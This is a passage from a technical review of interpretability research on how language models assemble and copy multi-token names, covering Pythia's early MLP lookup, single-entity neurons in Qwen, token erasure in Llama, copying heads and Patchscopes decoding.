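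Pythia does this work even when the prompt doesn't ask about sport. When the team gave it only a start-of-text marker and the name, the classifier could still identify the sport fairly accurately. Google DeepMind therefore proposed that early layers produce a multi-token embedding, a representation of the whole name at its last token from which attributes can be read linearly. It would play the same role for "Michael Jordan" as an ordinary token embedding does for a single-token word. The team tested this in detail for only three sports, and acknowledges that applying it to other facts is an extrapolation. The boundary at layer 6 is also partly arbitrary, because accuracy rose gradually and the team could have chosen almost any layer from 4 to 15.

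### Single-step detokenization and hash-and-lookup

Google DeepMind tested two explanations of how the five MLPs might turn the sum into a sport. In one, single-step detokenization, many neurons each compute an AND directly from the tokens and write every known fact about the athlete to the residual stream. Each athlete activates many neurons, each of which also responds to several other athletes. A neuron that responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan might also respond wrongly to Tim Jordan, but Michael Jordan's other neurons are shared with different players, so their errors differ. The correct facts add up across neurons, while the errors mostly cancel out.

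Under hash-and-lookup, the early MLPs first give each name a new vector $h$ that is nearly perpendicular to the vector of every other name, even one that shares a token. (A hash function similarly turns inputs into outputs that look random.) Later neurons then look up the result. A single basketball neuron could have the input weights $h_{\text{MJ}} + h_{\text{TD}}$, where the subscripts are the players' initials. For Tim Jordan,

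$$(h_{\text{MJ}} + h_{\text{TD}}) \cdot h_{\text{TJ}} \approx 0$$

so the neuron stays silent, but it still responds to both players. The sharing that caused trouble before is harmless once the names no longer overlap.

The team stated both ideas in an extreme form to make them easy to refute, and did not expect either to be exactly right.

### What refuted single-step detokenization

If each neuron reads the tokens directly, none of the five layers should depend on another's output. The team tested this by replacing what one MLP layer passes to another with its average over all athletes. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the connection started at layer 2. This result alone does not rule out direct reading, because layer 2 might change a token in the same way regardless of the token it is paired with, such as by doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might depend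 on that change.

Single-step detokenization also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete, because recognising the name is the same task each time. The team found nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan. They replaced the activation of each neuron in layers 2 to 6 with its average, one neuron at a time, and recorded how the probability of each correct answer changed. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft (1984) and a year in which he played at the Olympics (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. The test covers only one athlete, and other neurons may partly compensate for the one replaced, but the result is far from what the hypothesis predicts.

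A more elaborate test asked where the AND takes place. Let $A$ mean that the first name is "Michael" and $B$ that the surname is "Jordan". For any quantity in the model, the team averaged its value over names of each kind and calculated the non-linear excess:

$$E(A \wedge B) - E(\neg A \wedge B) - E(A \wedge \neg B) + E(\neg A \wedge \neg B)$$

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for a pure AND, 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for a simple sum of the two tokens, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for an OR. The averages came from every combination of about 100 first names and 100 surnames.

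For each neuron, the team measured how much its GELU increased the excess, multiplied this by the neuron's direct effect on the head that reads the sport, and summed the results. If these neurons computed the AND themselves, the total should match the whole excess that reaches the head. The median across athletes was 23% of that excess. The rest must come from neurons that pass on combinations detected by earlier neurons. The calculation involved many subjective choices, such as how to treat negative values, and the team is wary of relying on it too much. But none of the alternatives it tried came close to 100%, and together with the other two tests, this makes single-step detokenization very unlikely for these names.

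### What survived of hash-and-lookup

The pure version of hash-and-lookup also fails. The accuracy of a probe for the sport rises fairly smoothly from layer to layer, although there is a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. If the early layers only scrambled names, accuracy should not improve across them, and should then rise suddenly once lookup begins. MLP outputs are also larger for known names than for unknown ones, even in layer 1, before the reduced model begins. Pure hashing should treat both kinds of name alike, since the knowledge enters only at lookup.

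There is better evidence that the early layers do not preserve the sum. Let $f$ be the output of an MLP layer. If $f$ preserved the sum, then $f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan})$ would equal $f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$. The team measured the distance between these two totals and divided it by the distance it got when it replaced the mixed-up names with arbitrary unknown names. A ratio of 0 means the layer preserves the sum, and a ratio near 1 means sharing tokens with the real players no longer makes a difference.

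Most of the layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. Any non-linear function disturbs a sum, so some of this score is unavoidable, but MLPs with randomly shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4. Training has apparently made these layers much better at separating names that share a token. In the residual stream, which also retains the original sum, the ratio grew from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

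The team also found a neuron that seems to perform lookup. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 is more active for baseball players than for other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.89. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal from earlier layers, since its input and output weights point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.46). But it still reached an AUROC of 0.83 when the team removed the component of its input that aligned with the known baseball directions. On Wikipedia text, it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping", so it doesn't respond only to baseball.

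One experiment gave ambiguous evidence about whether the baseball neuron uses information unique to each person. The team took each athlete's vector and removed everything that the vectors of the other 1,500 or so athletes could account for. The neuron still identified baseball players slightly better than chance, at about 0.60. But if every baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus noise, this procedure doesn't fully remove the shared direction, and the neuron could be responding to what remains.

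The evidence fits a mixed version, in which the early MLPs separate names and also begin to add facts, and later ones do more of the lookup. Google DeepMind favours this version but admits that it is extremely hard to falsify. The team could not explain how the weights of the five layers turn a particular name into a particular sport, and says it mostly failed at this goal. It suggests that there may be little to explain, because knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone remember that George Brett played baseball. With no general rule to learn, training may produce any arrangement of weights that works. The team recommends treating the early MLPs as a large lookup table and studying the representations they produce instead.

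### Why a lookup table might use many neurons per fact

Later theoretical work gives a reason to expect such arrangements. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, build an MLP that stores facts without training. Given a vector $k_i$ for each name and a vector $v_i$ for the corresponding fact, they set

$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\,(Ak_i \odot Gk_i)^\top$$

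where $A$ and $G$ are random matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The output is approximately $\sum_i v_i \langle k_i, x\rangle^2$. Each stored fact therefore contributes in proportion to the square of the similarity between its name and the input.

The square lets the MLP distinguish correct names from mixed-up ones. Suppose that each token's vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, and that the MLP stores "basketball" for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Without the square, "Michael Jordan" scores 2 + 0 = 2 for basketball and "Michael Duncan" scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the MLP cannot distinguish them. With the square, the scores are 4 + 0 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2. Both facts use all of the random neurons, so no neuron is reserved for either player.

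This construction also stores far more facts with the same number of neurons. An MLP with $m$ neurons can store at most $m$ facts if each needs its own neuron. In the construction, the number of facts can grow roughly in proportion to $m \times d$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the length of the input vector (2,560 in Pythia 2.8B). That result assumes evenly spread vectors. Names that share tokens have vectors that are closer together, and Garcia and colleagues show that this lowers the capacity. They also find that attention supplies slightly noisy inputs, so the correct fact must score clearly higher than the others for the rest of the transformer to use it.

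*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, describes an earlier design that is closer to hash-and-lookup. One part of the MLP turns each name into a short code, and a linear decoder turns the code into the fact. Neither construction shows what training produces. But measurements suggest that trained language models store facts at close to the best possible rate, and according to Garcia and colleagues, a model that used one neuron per fact could not do so.

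### Neurons for compound words

The earliest evidence of neurons that respond to token combinations came from models that Elhage, Hume and colleagues designed to be easier to interpret (*Softmax Linear Units*, 2022). The "Libertarian" neurons that gave detokenization its name belong to these models. Their activation function multiplies each value by its softmax, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, it turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (2, 0, 2, 0). This preserves a feature concentrated in one neuron and weakens one spread evenly over many. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find an explanation rose from 35% to 60%.

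So the clean neurons are partly a result of the design. Elhage and colleagues also found signs that the models kept other features in very small activations, which a later rescaling step enlarges again.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for similar neurons in ordinary Pythia models. They chose 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different on their own. For every compound, they found individual neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from pairs containing only one of its words. But on a much larger sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated combinations. For example, one neuron in the smallest model fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Most of this variety was missing from the 20 strongest examples.

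A few such neurons can together identify a compound. In Pythia 1B, three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", and each also responds to other things. When Gurnee and colleagues added up the three neurons' activations, the total separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. Only one pair of tokens can occur at a given position, which limits the interference between the features that share these neurons.

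This looks much like single-step detokenization, which failed for athletes. The two results are compatible, because recognising a fixed phrase is easier than supplying several facts about a person. Gurnee and colleagues also didn't trace what the three neurons write to the residual stream, so later layers may well process their output further.

The weights offer some independent support. The AND gate needs a negative constant, the "− 1", to output zero when only one token is present. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that neurons in superposition would combine large input weights with large negative constants, and they found this pattern mainly in the early layers. They also found neurons that picked out athletes of a particular sport, but most of these responded to almost any word connected with the sport, and the "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

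### Neurons that respond to a single entity

The most direct challenge to the idea of a diffuse lookup comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched for what they call entity cells, neurons that respond to one particular person, place or thing. The name alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They took 200 popular entities and ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" through the model, recording every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They then ranked the neurons by

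$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation relative to its usual level on 399 generic prompts. A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly and about equally to every prompt about the entity. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities, although the search covered all 28 layers.

The researchers used only two prompts per entity, so the standard deviation in this formula is unreliable. A neuron can look perfectly consistent across two prompts by chance, and the ranking selects from about half a million neurons. The experiments that changed the neurons' activations are therefore more informative than the ranking.

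In one of these experiments, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a negative number. When they multiplied the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3, their measure of how well the model recalled facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, the intervention substantially reduced recall for the neuron's own entity without disrupting the model more generally.

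In the reverse experiment, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector there to the average over all entities, and then activated the neuron for the correct entity. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five. The model answered 1.8% of the questions correctly with the average vector alone, the same share with a different entity's neuron activated, and 63.3% with the correct neuron activated. In a separate count by entity, activating one neuron was enough for 74 of the 131 entities, and activating up to five neurons added only one more entity.

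Different forms of a name often have the same top neuron. This is true of most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama", of "FBI" and its full form, and of "Paris" in several scripts. These neurons can't be simple AND gates for one sequence of tokens, because the sequences differ. They might combine several gates, or respond to something that earlier layers have already assembled.

Some names in the list of neurons share a top neuron with their last word: "Atlético de Madrid" with "Madrid", "Helen of Troy" with "Troy", and "Empire of Japan" with "Japan". These neurons seem to respond to the last word rather than the whole entity. Many of the other names, such as "Paris" and "London", are usually single tokens and don't need combining, and "Obama" is distinctive enough to identify the person by itself. "Will Smith" is a better test because "Smith" alone gives little information about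 who is meant, and its neuron did pass the ablation check. Yona and colleagues did not test mixed-up names, however, so we don't know whether that neuron would also activate for another Smith.

The phenomenon depends heavily on the model. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron. Results were weaker in Qwen 3 8B and weaker still in other families:

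| Model | Entities that passed the ablation check (of 200) | Of these, entities for which activation restored recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, only 30% to 50% of altered names led to the same neuron. In OLMo, ablating the neuron for one entity also affected the entity used as a control.

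### Features that mark a name as known

Models also represent whether they recognise a name at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in Google's Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that describe each internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions are usually called features, and each can involve many neurons. The researchers counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it gave none. They looked for features that were active at the last token of names in one group but not the other.

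Some features did this for all four types of entity. One is active for "Michael Jordan", and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". In the two-billion-parameter model, the best features appear around layer 9, somewhat deeper than most of the single-entity neurons in Qwen. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version, it refused to answer almost every question. Strengthening the known-entity feature could make it invent facts about a fictitious player called Wilson Brown. These interventions were strong, about twice the usual length of the residual stream vector.

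The result for "Joordan" does not directly contradict the finding that misspellings of "Obama" activated the usual neuron in Qwen, because the models and names differ. A single model could also identify the likely person and detect that the spelling is unfamiliar.

Attribution graphs, which trace how features activate and suppress one another on a given prompt, suggest a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks a question, features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and they stay active for an unfamiliar name such as "Michael Batkin". Features specific to Michael Jordan activate others that represent a known entity or answer, and these suppress the refusal. The model therefore has an identifiable representation of Michael Jordan, but the graphs don't show that any single neuron encodes it.

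These known-entity features cannot do the lookup on their own, because they give the same signal for a known basketball player and a known city. They fit Google DeepMind's finding that Pythia's early MLPs treat known and unknown names differently. The MLP in layer 1 mattered little for choosing the right sport, but it seemed to help later heads detect whether the name belonged to an athlete.

### Whether single-entity neurons contradict the results in Pythia

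The two sets of findings conflict in one respect. If Pythia had a neuron for Michael Jordan like the one that Qwen 2.5 seems to have for Obama, replacing it should have damaged recall of all nine facts about him. Such a neuron would have stood out in Google DeepMind's comparison, which found none in layers 2 to 6. So single-entity neurons are not a general feature of name recognition in language models, and the weak results in Llama and Mistral also suggest this.

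The conflict is smaller than it looks because the interventions measure different things. Google DeepMind replaced each neuron's activation with its average value, which shows how much the model normally depends on that neuron. Multiplying the activation by −3 goes well beyond removing it and pushes the residual stream away from the entity. In the activation experiments, Yona and colleagues tried scaling factors of up to 200 and chose the best one for each entity. A neuron whose output points in the right direction could pass both the −3 test and the activation test while normally supplying only a modest share of the entity's representation. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that these neurons may only give access to facts that the model stores in a distributed way, and may not be the only route to them.

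The entities also differ, as Yona and colleagues chose some of the most famous people and places in the world, while many of the 1,500 athletes are much more obscure. Gurnee and colleagues cite studies of small artificial networks in which the most frequent and important features get their own neurons and rarer ones share neurons. Qwen 2.5 may do the same for names, using a nearly dedicated neuron for Obama but many shared neurons for a little-known baseball player. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because Michael Jordan is extremely famous and the same 200 entities gave much weaker results in other models of similar size.

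Yona and colleagues didn't include Pythia among their seven models, and nobody seems to have repeated the nine-fact test in Qwen. Replacing the Obama neuron's activation with its average and testing how well the model recalls many facts about him would show how much Qwen 2.5 normally relies on the neuron.

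## What the last token of a name stops encoding

As a model assembles a name at its last token, the individual tokens of the name become harder to recover from the vector there. Feucht and colleagues found this effect with probes fitted to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and named it token erasure. In "Star Wars", for example, information about "Star", and even about "Wars" itself, soon becomes hard to recover from the vector at "Wars". They had expected a probe to find "Star" there, because attention has just brought over information about it.

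### Where the probes fail

The probes were trained on a random sample of the Pile to predict tokens from the whole vocabulary. On other text from the Pile, the probes for current and previous tokens gradually became less accurate across layers, while the probes for the next token improved. Some loss of information about current and previous tokens is therefore normal, as the residual stream shifts from describing the text so far to predicting what follows.

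The loss is much more abrupt at the end of a name. Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", using only the prompts each model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3). At the last subject token, the probes' accuracy in identifying both that token and the ones before it fell sharply in the early layers, up to about layer 10. The first and middle tokens of a subject lost some information, but far less, and other tokens in the prompts showed no such drop.

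When a subject was a single token, the probes could still identify the token before it nearly 100% of the time. That preceding token isn't part of the name, so the sharp drop seems to affect tokens that the model has joined into a unit, not just any token that comes before a subject's last one.

Feucht and colleagues doubt that the effect arises because the probes saw too few names in training, since the probes should then do just as badly on the first and middle tokens of names. They also counted how often the test sequences occurred in the probes' training text. The median count was zero for both subject and non-subject sequences, and the effect remained when they removed the few non-subject sequences that were common in that text.

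CounterFact prompts are short and formulaic, so the researchers repeated the test on 500 Wikipedia articles. They probed Llama 2 at the last tokens of about 80,600 multi-token words and 36,700 named entities, leaving out dates, sums of money and other numerical entities. Both groups showed the same early drop, and so did the corresponding tests in Llama 3. At least by this measure, the models process multi-token words such as "northeastern" much as they process names such as "Eiffel Tower".

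### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues suggest that a model has an implicit vocabulary, a set of words, names and phrases that it treats as units even though its tokenizer splits them. They tried to list this vocabulary by searching text for sequences that show erasure. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, their erasure score is

$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{before}}}{2n + 1}$$

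Each $D$ measures the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that the probes assign to the correct token. $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop for the last token, read from its own vector. The other two come from probes that predict the tokens one and two positions back from each position in the sequence. $D_{\text{inside}}$ sums the drops for tokens in the sequence, and $D_{\text{before}}$ sums those for tokens before it. A sequence scores highly if its own tokens become unreadable while the preceding ones stay readable.

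Suppose the text is "She watched Star Wars" and each word is one token. With invented drops, the score for "Star Wars" has five terms:

| Probe reads the vector at | Token it should identify | Drop in probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | Wars | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Wars | Star | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| Wars | watched | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Star | watched | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Star | She | 0 | 0 |

The score is (0.6 + 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.05 − 0) / 5 = 0.23. The negative terms keep the method from selecting only part of a name. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". If the vector at "g" stops encoding "Cal", that drop lowers the score of the incomplete sequence "g", "ary".

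However, a high score does not always mean strong erasure. If the probabilities for the preceding tokens stayed constant, a two-token sequence could score at most 0.4. Yet "storm", a two-token sequence in Llama 2's list, averages 0.72. According to the formula, this can only happen if the probes became much better at identifying the tokens before "storm", which raises the score.

To divide a document into units, the algorithm scores every sequence, including single tokens, and ranks them by score. It accepts the top sequence, then the next one that doesn't overlap with any already accepted, and so on until it has covered the document. In a paragraph about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring multi-token sequences in Llama 2 were "dramatic" (0.58) and "twists" (0.56), while ", and fast whole" scored 0.02. The researchers then averaged the scores of all multi-token sequences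 that the algorithm found more than once in 500 documents.

The resulting vocabulary matches actual words and names poorly. The method recovered 1,808 sequences for Llama 2 from the Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or entities. It found only 1.6% of the multi-token words and 1.6% of the entities in the articles. Excluding sequences found only once may explain part of this low recall. Recall was even lower, at 0.2% to 0.3%, when the researchers measured the drop up to layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of layer 9.

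For Llama 3, the method recovered 892 sequences from the same articles, and only about 5% were multi-token words or entities. On text from the Pile, the share was 3%. Feucht and colleagues point out that Llama 3's tokenizer has four times as many entries as Llama 2's, so its implicit vocabulary may contain longer phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". That would explain some of the difference, but the list also includes "order of the NK", which is hard to regard as a unit. Llama 2's list includes "enn State" as well as "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic". There is no independent record of which sequences a model treats as units, so a strange entry could be a real unit or a mistake. Erasure is clear when averaged over thousands of names, but the score is too unreliable to show whether a model has joined the tokens of a particular name.

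### Whether the information is gone

A linear probe can fail even if the vector still contains the information. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reported that a learned linear mapping could usually recover a token's identity from its vector, though not always in later layers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost never produce identical vectors at the last token. Because a transformer's output changes smoothly with its weights, the weight settings that give two given prompts the same vector are so rare that random initialisation has zero probability of choosing one, and gradient descent does not lead to one either. The researchers also compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no identical vectors in any model or layer they tested.

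So the vector at "Wars" should not be exactly the same after "Star" and after "Clone". This guarantee is weak, because the rest of the model may not be able to use the difference. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair of vectors was only 0.001 apart. Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that reconstructs prompts perfectly, but it reads the vectors at every position, including the one at "Star", and they leave efficient recovery from a single vector to future work. Even an inversion method that works well can fail when the information is present. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), many of the mistakes involve very common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings are so close to others that a tiny error leads to the wrong token.

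Some evidence also suggests that token information can become readable again. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for the current token in newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the output. Attention could hardly have restored the information from earlier positions, because the model processes those positions without access to the current token and can at most predict it from them. Much of the information must therefore have stayed in the vector in a form that the middle-layer probes couldn't read. But these results are averages over all kinds of token, so information about the last token of a name may not recover in the same way.

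Another possibility is that the model replaces "Star" and "Wars" with a code for the whole film series. Later layers could perhaps work out from this code that the name begins with "Star". A linear probe cannot do this for names absent from its training text, as most of the test sequences were. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites token erasure alongside work that reconstructs a multi-token name from a single vector, and this explanation would also reconcile the two.

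### Whether erasure is part of assembling a name

Feucht and colleagues call erasure a "footprint" of the process that forms words and names. The pattern fits that description because erasure occurs at the last token, affects tokens inside the name, and roughly coincides with the early layers in which information about the subject collects at that last token. But they didn't intervene on erasure, so their results can't show whether a model needs to erase the tokens to represent the name.

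The timing suggests that erasure may be a later step. In the same Llama 2 model, the two- and three-token words in Busigin and Pinter's study are combined by about layer 5, whereas token information continues to fade until about layer 10. The comparison is rough because those were ordinary words that had been split artificially. Google DeepMind found that early MLPs in Pythia separate names that share a token. Erasure could also be a by-product of this process, since MLP outputs that don't preserve the sum of the tokens would make each token harder to read linearly. One could test whether erasure matters by adding the lost token information back at layer 10 and checking whether the model still recalls the right facts.

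The experiments also leave out names that the model doesn't know. The CounterFact test excluded every prompt that the model got wrong, and Llama has presumably seen many of the entities in Wikipedia during training. Feucht and colleagues suggest testing the names of invented towns and obscure people. If erasure depends on recognising the name, it should be weaker for these names, and the score might then indicate how familiar a name is. Such a test would have to control for predictability, since the last token of a famous name is often easy to guess. Ferrando and colleagues considered whether predictability could explain their known-entity features in Gemma, and found almost no correlation between the features and token probability.

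### Two routes for copying a name

Erasure at "Wars" does not prevent a model from repeating "Star Wars", because the vector at "Star" still encodes "Star", and the model can attend to each token in turn. Attention heads called induction heads do this. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model has just begun to repeat it with "w". An induction head attends to the earlier "ax", because it follows a "w", and raises the probability of "ax" as the next token.

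Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found other heads that copy whole words or names. Their test used a series of random tokens followed by a name, and then the same random tokens again, so that the model should repeat the name next. They saved each head's output just before the repeated name and patched it into a run in which the first half of the prompt was different, leaving nothing to copy. They then supplied the name's first token, $c_1$, and measured how much the patch had raised the probability of the second token, $c_2$:

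$$\text{concept copying} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{unpatched})\Big]$$

The set $C$ contained 1,024 subjects from CounterFact. Because the patch comes before $c_1$, a head that raises the probability of $c_2$ must carry information about more than the next token. For comparison, the researchers also ranked heads by how much they raise the probability of the next token in a random sequence. In four models of seven to eight billion parameters, the two rankings overlapped little.

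The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama 2 is about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token-copying heads attend to "window", while the concept-copying heads attend to "ane", where the representation of the whole word should be. But even the best concept-copying head in Llama 2 raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the next best. Copying scores this small can rank the heads, but they are weak evidence of how much the model relies on them.

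Removing the heads gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave the models a list of ten words and a second list to complete with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the first. They then removed the highest-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with average values. In Llama 2, removing concept-copying heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of nonsense tokens intact. Removing token-copying heads had the opposite effect. Llama 2 could still copy ordinary English words after either intervention, since the other kind of head could copy them.

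Without its 32 strongest token-copying heads, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated, writing "many times" instead of "in many cases" and changing the order of the clauses. Llama 3 replaced a Python loop with a shorter equivalent expression. Both models kept the meaning but not the exact wording, as one would expect if they were reading from representations that no longer specify the tokens.

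Token-copying and concept-copying heads are less clearly separated in other cases. In Pythia, removing token-copying heads also damaged translation, and in OLMo 2, removing concept-copying heads also damaged nonsense copying. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less text than the other models. The distinction was also weaker for single-token words in Llama 2. In these words, the next token to copy is also the end of the word, so both kinds of head would attend to the same vector.

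### What the copying heads can read

The weights of these heads can also be used to examine the vector at the last token. Multiplying a head's output and value matrices gives a matrix that extracts what the head would normally copy. Feucht and colleagues added up these matrices for the 80 strongest concept-copying heads and called the result a concept lens. When they applied it to the vector at "inals" in "cardinals", it produced words about birds, baseball or the Catholic Church, depending on the prompt. Neither "card" nor "inals" has any of these meanings by itself.

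Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, made the same kind of lens from the token-copying heads. They tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on the last-token vectors of words in Llama 2. With the concept lens, the nearest vector was correct up to 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the original vectors. The token lens worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both lenses are linear, so some information about a word's written form remains linearly readable at its last token. However, the test involved choosing the right word from a short list, which is much easier than identifying a token among 32,000, and common words like "code" may be single tokens anyway.

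This difference in difficulty may also explain how induction heads can still copy names. After the model has written "Star", an induction head finds the earlier "Wars" by detecting that "Star" came before it. The head could not do this if erasure had removed every trace of "Star" from the position of "Wars". But it only needs to distinguish "Star" from the few other tokens in the prompt, so a faint trace might be enough. Heads in early layers could also make the match before the trace fades, or the concept-copying heads could supply "Wars" instead. Neither study tested these possibilities.

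### Copying names in the late layers

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined which layers copy a name from the prompt. They gave Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, simple prompts. In one, they told it that Einstein is a friend and then asked for the friend's name. They used 50 one-token names, such as "Einstein", and 50 two-token names, such as "Emily Dickinson".

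To test one group of layers, they ran the model on the name up to the start of that group and saved the vector at the name's position. They inserted this vector into a prompt that had an unrelated token in place of the name, and ran only that group of layers. They then moved the vector at the answer position into another run without the name, and let the model finish. The name could therefore affect the answer only through the group being tested.

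Moving vectors between runs in groups of 8, 10 or 12 layers never produced the name when the group was in the first half of the network. Success was highest around layer 20 and again near the end, with a weak region around layer 24. Blocking attention to the name in eight layers at a time caused the most failures in the two high-success regions. This fits the idea that exact wording stays available at the name's own position until late in the network. However, the experiments that moved vectors used only the one-token names and counted any correct name for the person as a success, so they can't show how the model copies the pieces of a longer name in order.

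Copying the exact name also depends on the words around it. He et al. stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, while the position that produces the answer could still attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". In two of the five prompt formats, it often gave a wrong answer altogether, such as "Mouse" instead of "Nobel" when the task was to pick the person's name from a list. In those two formats, the answer position paid much less attention to the name, and restoring that attention brought back nearly all the correct identities.

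The surrounding words mostly don't store the name. When the researchers blocked the answer position from attending to the name, nearly all answers were wrong, even though the other words had attended to it normally. Adding an accurate description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" helped somewhat, while "a human" barely helped. The surrounding words seem to direct later attention to the name, and they can do this early, since letting them attend to it in layers 5 and 6 alone restored much of the exact copying.

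The answer "George" resembles the paraphrases that Llama 2 produced without its token-copying heads, because both refer to the right thing but lose the exact words. "Orwell" and "Tolkien" are each a single token in Qwen3, so the model had no pieces to join or erase. Token erasure therefore does not fully explain the difference between identifying who a name refers to and reproducing the name exactly.

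## Decoding a whole name from one vector, and supplying one

Linear probes mostly fail to recover a name's tokens from the vector at its last token, but the language model can often spell out the whole name from that vector. To test this, researchers copy the vector into a second prompt that asks for the name or a description of it, and let the model write. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) developed this into a general method in *Patchscopes*.

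### Reading a name layer by layer

The model first processes a source prompt that contains the name, and the experimenter saves the vector $h$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. The model then processes a target prompt with a placeholder such as "x" at position $i^*$. At layer $\ell^*$, the experimenter replaces the placeholder's vector:

$$\bar h^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f(h^{\ell}_{i})$$

The function $f$ can leave the vector unchanged or apply a learned mapping. The model continues from there and generates text. Attention cannot retrieve anything more from the name, because the target prompt doesn't contain it. The later layers can still add knowledge, so the text may include information that the vector did not encode.

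Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied this to "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama. Their target prompt listed three other entities with short descriptions and ended with the placeholder. They inserted the vector at "Wales" from each early layer into the same layer of the target run, and the model described it as follows:

| Layer | Description generated (shortened) |
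|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by queens |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales, first wife of Prince Charles |

The vector seems to incorporate the name from right to left. With "Alexander the Great", the descriptions were first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander. These examples are hand-picked, but the researchers also tested the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a dataset of factual questions. They measured how many words the generated descriptions shared, in order, with descriptions from Wikipedia. The overlap grew over the first five layers and then slowly shrank, and it was much lower for the least popular entities.

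The decline after layer 5 may come from the insertion method rather than from the vector losing the entity. If the experimenter inserts a vector at layer 8, the layers below still hold the representation of "x", and the words the model generates afterwards can attend to it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this contaminates the descriptions.

### Which words a model can put back together

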